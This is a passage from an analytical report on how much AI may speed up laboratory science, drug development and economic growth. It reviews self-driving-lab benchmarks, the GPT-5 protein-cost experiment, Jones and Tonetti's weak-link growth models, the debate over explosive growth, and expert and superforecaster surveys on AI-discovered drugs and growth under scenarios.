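Some large speedup factors also measure throughput, meaning how many experiments a laboratory finishes in a week, rather than how soon each one finishes. The mobile chemistry robot was 40 times faster than a person partly because it handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock. Higher throughput helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, but less when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last, because all 16 samples in a batch return their results at the same time.

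Errors add further delay because someone has to find and fix them. Liang calculates that a 100-step process succeeds only 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success. In practice, people or software check the work along the way, which raises the odds of success but takes time.

The few speedup figures for whole stretches of drug research are smaller than those for individual tasks. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than usual. The developer of the lung-scarring drug now in Phase III reported a larger gain, taking 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with at least five to six years by ordinary methods. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither covers human trials.

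### Measurements from automated laboratories

AI could speed up physical lab work most in self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and measure the result, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next experiment. People set the goal and the limits.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that tested how much it helps to have an algorithm choose the experiments in materials science and chemistry. Their main measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to rise with the number of variables, such as ingredients and temperatures, the laboratory had to adjust at once.

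Most of these studies compared the algorithm with choosing experiments at random, which competent chemists don't do. Comparisons with people are rare. In one, a simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, a factor of 1.3. Another compared 50 expert chemists with an algorithm on a problem with ten variables. The chemists got 15% better yields over the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook their average by the fifteenth and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists did. The advantage over human experts is therefore probably greater than 1.3 on complicated problems and less than 6 on ordinary ones.

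This matters for the Vienna estimate because Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how fast existing methods could run and deliberately left out any reduction in the number of experiments. Suppose the three incompressible months in their example consist of many short rounds of growing cells. If AI cut the number of rounds sixfold, half a month of waiting would remain and the project would take 1.1 months instead of 3.6. With the 1.3-fold saving, it would take 2.9 months. A project that repeats an experiment can therefore take less time even if no single round can be sped up. One three-month follow-up of a group of patients offers no such saving.

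Adesiji and colleagues also found that the algorithm's lead over random choice was greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A robot can run that many in a day or two, but a company that can afford only two Phase III trials falls far short of that number.

The most detailed test in biology connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an attempt to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 29,000 mixtures. The best one produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698, and its yield was 27% higher. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory achieved the $698 result, told Scientific American,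 for *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that the new result was "a pretty big deal".

The benchmark is fair for cost, since Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices. It is a poor guide to speed, because no human team attacked the same problem with the same robots. The AI's contribution is also hard to separate from the staff's. Ginkgo's employees wrote the robots' instructions, reformulated some of the chemicals after the first results varied too much, and improved the DNA and cell extract halfway through. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had internet access and the Stanford paper, and Smith and colleagues credit all these changes together for the jump in performance that followed. The best recipes may not work for every protein. When the team tried one on 12 other proteins, it could detect nine of them.

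Each mixture usually had to sit for 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least five days of waiting, but the project took six months. Reagent supply, quality checks, the queue for the machines and changes to the method took far more time than the biology did. The last three rounds took only two months. In a project like this, better logistics could greatly speed up the work without more intelligence.

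Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have since automated more of the chain. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), their AutoDNA system plans and runs DNA experiments from a typed request, using more than 20 types of equipment, while people restock chemicals and service the machines. It matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several protocols side by side 3.2 times faster. This throughput gain is modest next to the 25x in the advanced scenario.

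Several of the most striking numbers measure efficiency or enzyme activity, not speed. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a common procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. The University of Illinois reported that AI and robots had improved the activity of an enzyme used in animal feed 26-fold. Such gains shorten a project only if the procedure or the enzyme was holding it up.

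A faster laboratory may not produce correct results faster. The A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders to make new materials, runs experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher, according to Scientific American. In 2023 its team announced in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claim, and the journal later published a correction. The speed-up in making materials that other scientists accept was less than 100-fold, and nobody has measured how much less.

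### What runs short when thinking is cheap

Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit scientific progress if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the science that can be done on a computer. His paper, *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, published in October, does not address when that might happen. He argues that ideas, code and analysis would become plentiful, while four other things would become scarce: good choices about which ideas to pursue, access to the physical world, proof that a result holds, and institutions with the authority to act on it. He calls this shift a "scarcity inversion".

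DeBardeleben illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and only two fit the measuring instrument's schedule. Doubling the proposals to 20,000 would still leave two measurements, though the proposals might be better. He notes that a validated simulation makes each hour on the instrument more valuable because it rules out weak candidates beforehand.

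Recent experiments show the same narrowing on a smaller scale. An AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers picked five of the amino acids to test. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, suggested existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia. Human experts chose which drugs to test and guided the tests. The tests used cells grown in a dish, so they are not evidence that the drugs help patients, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cautions.

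Choosing and checking are also kinds of thinking, so AI should speed them up too. DeBardeleben grants that agents will improve both, but argues that a model can't reason its way to a measurement nobody has made, and that public authority has to come from an institution that someone can hold to account. His argument is strongest for physical access. For selection, the evidence is thin but supports him so far. In the Ginkgo experiment, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs for the first three rounds. Top-performing mixtures came from designs with low scores as well as high ones.

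DeBardeleben uses mathematics, which needs no laboratory, as an example of what happens without the physical limit. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks of a certain kind, with 126 entries. In 2026, up to October 7, it logged 192 new records across 80 of those entries. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written after being given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben thinks that even in mathematics, formalizing, reviewing and absorbing such results is now the slow part.

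His paper contains no estimate of how much faster science would go, and his conclusion, that places with rare instruments and protected data will matter more, serves the interests of a national laboratory. Physical access could become the tightest constraint even if research ran several times faster than today. In the Vienna table, for example, laboratory work takes up nearly all of a project that has shrunk from 36 months to 12.

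Spending partly determines how tight the constraint becomes. The US government opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington state in December 2025, and officials want to link such sites into a network. This kind of spending helps most where scientists can standardize samples and procedures, as with the small plastic plates that Ginkgo's robots handle. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help less in fields that rely on one-off observations, field campaigns or very large facilities.

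## Economic models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Slow steps hold back whole economies much as they hold back a research project. Economists call these steps weak links, meaning essential tasks that are hard to automate and so limit total output. One version of the idea is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Aghion, Jones and Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI and suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on essential things they struggle to improve.

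### The task model

Suppose a country's output comes from many tasks, such as writing software, welding, driving lorries and nursing. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle, so extra wheels are worthless without more frames. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. Between 0 and 1, other tasks can partly replace a scarce one, but the scarce task still limits total output, however much of the others is done.

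In its simplest form, the formula for total output Y is:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so an abundant task adds little to the sum, which depends mostly on the scarce ones. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and an economy with two tasks produces 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). With 2 units of each task, output is 1. Multiplying the first task by ten raises output to about 1.8, and an unlimited amount raises it to 2.

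### What one free task is worth

The same formula shows how much richer an economy would be if one task became free and unlimited while everything else stayed fixed. In competitive markets, each task's share of total costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Call the free task's share s. As its amount grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

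new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this equals 1/(1 − s), the ceiling in Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time. The table shows how many times larger output becomes for other values.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
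| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told business school alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would therefore make Americans only 2% richer. The slides of Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The table gives the same result at σ = 0.5, but the rule works only for small shares. At the same σ, an infinite amount of a task that makes up a third of GDP raises GDP by 50%.

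Jones's own research now uses a lower σ. In the March 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3, which cuts the gain from free software to under 1%. They also estimate the gain if AI did, for free, everything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. They report a gain of 18%, though their formula gives 19%. In January, with σ at 0.5, they had put the same gain at 50%.

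These sums hold the other tasks fixed, so they assume that the people AI replaces do no other work. If those people all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and it would double at σ = 0.5. Retraining on that scale would take years, but the static formula understates the eventual gain.

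The case for a low σ rests mostly on studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines. One survey of these studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and the recent ones that Jones and Tonetti cite find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these estimates are upper limits on σ, because part of the measured swapping comes from machines taking over new tasks. Separate evidence comes from computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing easily replaced other inputs, that share should have risen.

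### What automation did after 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

To estimate the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. For US private business, the resulting share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

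Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, because people's slower progress at the remaining tasks would have held it back.

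The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true automation rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "weak link" in their results.

### Three futures at two speeds

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the model, ideas get harder to find at about the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. The open questions are how fast machines improve and what happens to the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with machines improving as fast as they have in private business since 1950, and again with machines improving as fast as in the computer industry, where they gained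 9.5 points a year on people.

| What happens to the last human tasks | At the speed of private business | At the speed of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Income eventually becomes infinite | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |
| People keep about 3% of tasks for ever | Growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year |
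| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

Infinite income is a mathematical result that no real economy could reach. It comes from a feedback loop that starts once machines do everything, including building more machines. If $2.50 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, owners reinvest a fifth of the output, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year, the stock of machinery grows by 3% a year (0.2/2.5 minus 0.05). Doubling the machines' productivity raises the growth rate to 11%, and doubling it again raises it to 27%.

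At the private-business speed, the three futures look the same for about 75 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. At the computer-industry speed, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between.

The projections have changed with each version. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives the January figures as a 19% gain by 2060 and, with full automation, infinite income in about two centuries. Jones's May slides show slightly faster growth than the March paper at both speeds.

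### Which numbers drive the result

For the future in which the human share shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti reduce the long-run outcome to one number, Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the yearly automation rate, 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks, and 3% is the economy's present growth, including population growth. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and if Φ is below 1 it settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which is assumed to be 1% a year.

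With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is just below 1 (0.95 in the full calculation, which gives the 19% in the table). At σ = 0.5 it would be 1.3, and growth would explode. If the true automation rate were half as high, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3% a year. Very long-run growth therefore depends on small changes in numbers that nobody knows well. Results for the next few decades are less sensitive to σ, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3, along with other revisions, only reduced the 2060 gain from 19% to 13%. These results are very sensitive to how fast machines take over tasks, which is the main difference between the two speeds.

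Jones bases his starting point on history. In an essay for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the rate. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2026), reports a calculation from the essay in which AI replaces 50% of economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. That matches the formula's result for half of all costs at σ = 0.2.

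Jones accepts that growth may well accelerate, and he expects AI to change the world far more over thirty years than the internet did. He also points out that weak links delay the benefits more than the dangers, because harm can come from breaking just one link. An AI that is superhuman at software could help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory long before it makes everyone rich.

Other economists have made smaller estimates for the coming decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points.

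### The case for explosive growth

The opposing view, which has an older literature, is that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch, reviewed the arguments for this view and gave three reasons it could happen. Companies could add AI workers as easily as they add machines, so output would no longer depend on slow population growth. The number of AI workers could rise very quickly. And automating many tasks quickly would give a large one-off boost.

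Erdil and Besiroglu then weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines take over every task. The two pairs disagree about how soon machines can do the last tasks, and whether something other than labour then becomes scarce.

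The data scientist Dominic Coey raised a different kind of objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026). He accepts the model as an account of past growth but finds nothing in it specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task, whereas companies would presumably aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The model also has no way for AI to improve AI in particular.

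Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from past data will stay the same as AI advances. One of them, the exponent φ, determines how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2. If AI raised it to −1 by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would explode. Coey notes that evidence that AI changes φ is still mostly anecdotal.

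Two more of Coey's suggestions concern labour. Economists could add to the model "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. This would matter most if these workers could also do physical work, because the static formula already treats all computer-based work as free and still gives only a modest gain. Economists could also let machines help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of only replacing them. For example, the model doesn't currently allow better equipment to help a nurse care for more patients.

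The argument about aiming at the bottleneck is most relevant to medicine, where the record is discouraging. Drug companies have had a strong incentive to raise the Phase II pass rate and have tried for decades, yet approvals per dollar fell. AI may do better, but a strong incentive evidently doesn't remove a bottleneck quickly when the underlying biology is poorly understood.

Bayesian Investor, a blog on forecasting and markets, disagreed with Jones in July 2026. Its author expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030. He expects the same for the tasks that Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, wherever growth requires them. He thinks AI broke with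 the historical trend about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help it with others, but that AI has not yet grown enough for this to show much in Jones's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

Much of the blog's evidence concerns software. It relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete. The blog's author asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work, citing two research projects on robot dexterity, and thinks the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. But robots that are dexterous in demonstrations are still some way from being able to rewire any house, and Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the US military's 2005 race for them.

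The blog's author also says that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, which contains only labour and machines, but not in a world that also needs energy, land and minerals. He expects energy to limit growth after 2030. With σ below 1, a shortage of any of these inputs would restrain output as the labour shortage did, though perhaps at a much higher level.

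### Thinking as an input to medical research

None of these models has a medical or space sector, but the formula also applies to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, which weights thinking at 0.7 and physical inputs at 0.3, corresponds to σ = 1. In that case, 10,000 times as much thinking with the same equipment multiplies research effort by about 630, enough for their century of progress in a decade. This multiplier falls sharply as σ decreases.

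| σ between thinking and physical inputs | Rise in research effort from 10,000 times more thinking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 630-fold |
| 0.75 | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold |

At σ = 0.5, research effort would rise 3.3-fold, which would speed up progress only about 2.5-fold under the original estimate's allowance for duplicated work. Restoring the 630-fold rise in research effort would require laboratories and equipment to expand about 200-fold. This need for physical capacity is why discussions of abundant intelligence quickly turn to robots and factories.

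The right σ for drug research is uncertain. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti use describe how firms combine workers and machines across whole industries, and a laboratory may be more flexible than a factory. Amodei's prediction that the limits will loosen implies that σ is higher over ten years than over one. The yeast, leukaemia and protein studies described earlier show that AI can choose experiments, but not that it can replace them.

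Task models also measure output per year, so they are better at forecasting how many new treatments arrive each year than when a particular one will arrive. They do not include delays that extra input cannot shorten, such as patient follow-up or the flight to Mars.

For spaceflight, the closest historical comparison in Jones and Tonetti's data is probably carmaking, another industry that turns designs into complex machines. Between 1987 and 2017, productivity in making computers and electronics grew by 12.8% a year, or about 47-fold. Carmakers bought the cheaper computers and automated about 2.4% of their remaining human tasks each year, but their productivity grew by only 1.7% a year, or about 1.7-fold. Little of the very large gain in computing reached carmaking, though cheap computing was a much narrower advance than AI that could design cars would be.

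### GDP and the value of a cure

We could forecast GDP correctly and still learn little about medicine, because GDP counts goods and services at roughly what people pay for them, and a medicine's price can be far below its value to the patient. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. He could not have bought at any price the kind of antibiotic that now costs a few dollars.

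Economists can put a rough value on such gains by looking at what people pay to reduce their risk of death. Jones uses $10 million per statistical life, which means a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. A pill that costs $100 a year and cuts the yearly chance of death by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $10,000 a year to the person who takes it, but GDP would include only the $100 in sales. If the pill also kept people out of hospital, total health care spending could fall.

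Trammell and Jones used the growth in this value of life to estimate how much better off Americans have become. Their abstract reports that lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculations from consumption show it roughly doubling. The method is fragile, because if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they used, the same calculation shows that well-being fell by more than half, which is hard to believe. The method supports the direction of the correction better than its size.

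GDP has similar trouble with free goods, because standard statistics capture little of their value to users. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) used choice experiments to estimate that value for products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras. AI that gives good medical advice for free would raise the same problem.

A forecast of 13% extra income by 2060 does not rule out a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, and growth of 10% a year does not guarantee one, since the money could go into data centres and robots. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's whole effect on growth. *GDP alone cannot measure human progress and well-being* (Prettner, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends healthy lifetime income, which accounts for health as well as earnings. For a particular disease, deaths and new cases are more direct measures.

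## Surveys and conditional forecasts

The growth models depend on a few numbers that nobody knows well, such as how easily thinking can replace laboratory work. Surveys don't need to specify these numbers, because respondents weigh such factors privately and report only their conclusions. For spillover, those conclusions are often conditional forecasts, such as a 65% chance of some treatment within five years of AGI. This probability does not measure how much AGI would contribute to the treatment, though it is easily mistaken for that.

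### What a conditional forecast measures

To find how much difference a forecaster expects AGI to make, we need her forecasts for the same year with and without it, and surveys often don't ask for the second. In an invented example, she gives a 40% chance that doctors will be able to prevent most Alzheimer's disease by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2032. She thinks AGI adds five percentage points if her forecast without it is 35%, but 35 points if that forecast is 5%.

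The difference between the two forecasts can still mislead about AGI's effect, because futures with early AGI may differ in other ways that matter for medicine. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will spend heavily on science over the next decade, and that AGI arrives by 2032 in 80% of the futures with heavy spending and 20% of those with light spending. The table gives the chance of preventing Alzheimer's in each case.

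| | With AGI by 2032 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending on science | 50% | 40% |
| Light spending on science | 20% | 10% |
| Overall | 44% | 16% |

Early AGI raises the chance by ten percentage points whether or not spending is heavy. The overall chances with and without early AGI differ by 28 points because spending is heavy in 80% of the futures with early AGI and 20% of those without it. The other 18 points come from this difference in spending.

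Early AGI could arrive together with an investment boom, open trade in computer chips or the absence of a major war, each of which would help medicine even without AGI. A forecast of medical progress conditional on early AGI would then overstate what AGI does for patients. It would understate the effect if a military race produced AGI early and diverted money from health research.

People who ask what will happen to the economy if a party wins an election usually want to know what its victory would cause, but a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily tell them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasting. Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund bets when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters don't have that problem, and they now match or beat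 the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought they still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of the missing half, the forecast without AGI. Alexander asked an AI forecaster built by FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the sort of goal some philanthropists had just started to fund. It estimated 7%, and its explanation described the goal as very hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration".

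It gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine work have failed. Under the project's own plan, a product is at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for Phase III trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. And the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real fall in cases might be hard to prove.

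AGI would probably help most with the vaccines. It might shorten the trials somewhat, but it is hard to see how it would make people use the spray. A forecaster who gave a much higher figure for a world with AGI would need to explain which of these steps AGI would change.

### The expert panel's forecast for drugs

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the largest regular survey on these subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who answer questions about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. For most quantities, respondents give a median and a range that they expect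 to contain the true value half the time. They also explain their reasoning. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

The panel's second survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), covered science and medicine. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. They estimated the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that would come from AI-discovered drugs or products derived from them. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040.

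The public and the superforecasters gave similar figures for 2027 and 2030, but for 2040 the public expected 15% and the superforecasters 45%. Superforecasters are usually a little more cautious than experts about AI, and this is one of the few questions on which they were clearly more optimistic. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue by 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

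Respondents with high forecasts expected AI to speed up the rounds of designing and testing molecules, and perhaps to simplify trials by simulating how drugs act in the body. They cited the high Phase I pass rates of AI-discovered drugs. Several wrote that AI would be a standard tool of drug discovery by 2040. Some noted that a few drugs earn most of the money, so one or two very successful AI-discovered medicines could dominate the total.

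Respondents with low forecasts replied that getting a drug through trials and approval takes more than ten years, and that the AI-discovered drugs that had moved quickly through Phase I fell back to the average in Phase II. Several thought large drug companies would be slow to change how they work. Others suspected that AI would mainly produce treatments for rare diseases, and that these would have small sales. Some respondents with high forecasts expected the US government to loosen the rules, while some with low forecasts thought disruption at the FDA would delay approvals.

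Some of the disagreement was about which drugs count as AI-discovered. Murphy and colleagues define them as drugs found with AI methods available after 2022. Some respondents still took the term to cover earlier machine-learning tools, and one asked whether older statistical methods would qualify. Another wrote that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III. But the psoriasis pill due for an FDA decision in early 2027 must have been in Phase III by then, so that respondent either didn't count it or didn't know of it.

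The definition matters most for 2030. A drug takes roughly seven to ten years from its first human trial to approval, so most drugs approved in 2030 will have entered trials by 2023. Very few of them can have come from methods that appeared after 2022. A 5% share by then therefore requires either a broad definition or unusually fast trials. The 2040 forecast depends on drugs that enter trials by about 2033, and chemists will have to find most of those with the AI of the next few years.

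A more serious limitation is that a share of sales measures adoption rather than benefit to patients. If every company used AI to design its molecules and nothing else changed, the share would approach 100% even though patients would get the same number of new medicines at the same speed. Using AI to improve trials could bring every drug to market sooner without raising the share. The superforecasters' 45% may therefore reflect a belief that AI will be widely used more than a belief that it will cure more people.

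The same survey asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" by 2030. Experts expected about 30%, up from 3% in 2022, and the public expected about 21%. This too measures adoption, and it depends on what authors write in their abstracts. Some respondents gave low figures because they thought AI would become as ordinary as a computer and authors would stop mentioning it.

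The panel's clearest early forecast about physical work concerned driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. The institute has since run a survey on robotics. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, which covers manual jobs, some forecasters gave reasons to expect a slow start. Ľuboš Saloky considered humanoid robots still experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use a lot of energy, though he saw almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Yann Riviere added that replacing seven million workers would first require building a great many robots. Another forecaster expected effects soon because robot companies are targeting these jobs specifically.

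All the drug forecasts date from 2025, and the panel's view of AI has changed since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The panel's drug forecast may have changed less, because drug sales depend much less on what AI can do in a given year.

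### Economists and a world of rapid AI progress

The panel's drug question has no condition attached. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts with and without conditions. They first asked respondents to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. Then they described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, and asked how likely each one was and how the economy would perform if AI reached it. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop* gives the sample as 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

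| Scenario for 2030 | Research | Freelance software jobs | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | AI handles half of those that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI handles almost all that take five days | Robots do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis go anywhere people can drive |
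| Rapid | AI researchers cut years of work to months or even days | AI outperforms every freelancer | Robots can help in any home or factory |

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

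The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. But the median forecast for economic growth in every group was only 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 1.7 to 2.0% typical of official and private projections. Economists explained the modest growth forecasts by citing past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The United States grew at a similar rate after the Second World War. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% now to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. According to Klement on Investing, respondents expected no extra growth in the slow scenario and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in the moderate one.

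When economists were asked to imagine machines that do years of research in months, they added about one percentage point to their growth forecasts. An economy that grows 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% is 21% larger after twenty years. The economists' forecast is far closer to the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, in which growth barely changes for decades, than to the faster one, in which it nears 10% by 2040.

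The figure is more striking because the rapid scenario already includes robots that can work in any factory, so much of the spillover into physical work is assumed. Economists who still forecast 3.5% presumably think that firms will be slow to buy and use the robots, or that something other than labour will run short. Some respondents may also not have fully taken in the scenario and simply adjusted a familiar number upwards. Assuming AI that can broadly replace human labour, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%.

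Because the same people answered for each scenario, the difference between a respondent's rapid-progress and slow-progress forecasts comes closer to measuring the effect of AI progress than a single conditional forecast does. But respondents might imagine the scenarios differing in other ways, for example by assuming that rapid progress happens only if investors stay confident and trade stays open.

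### Disagreement about effects

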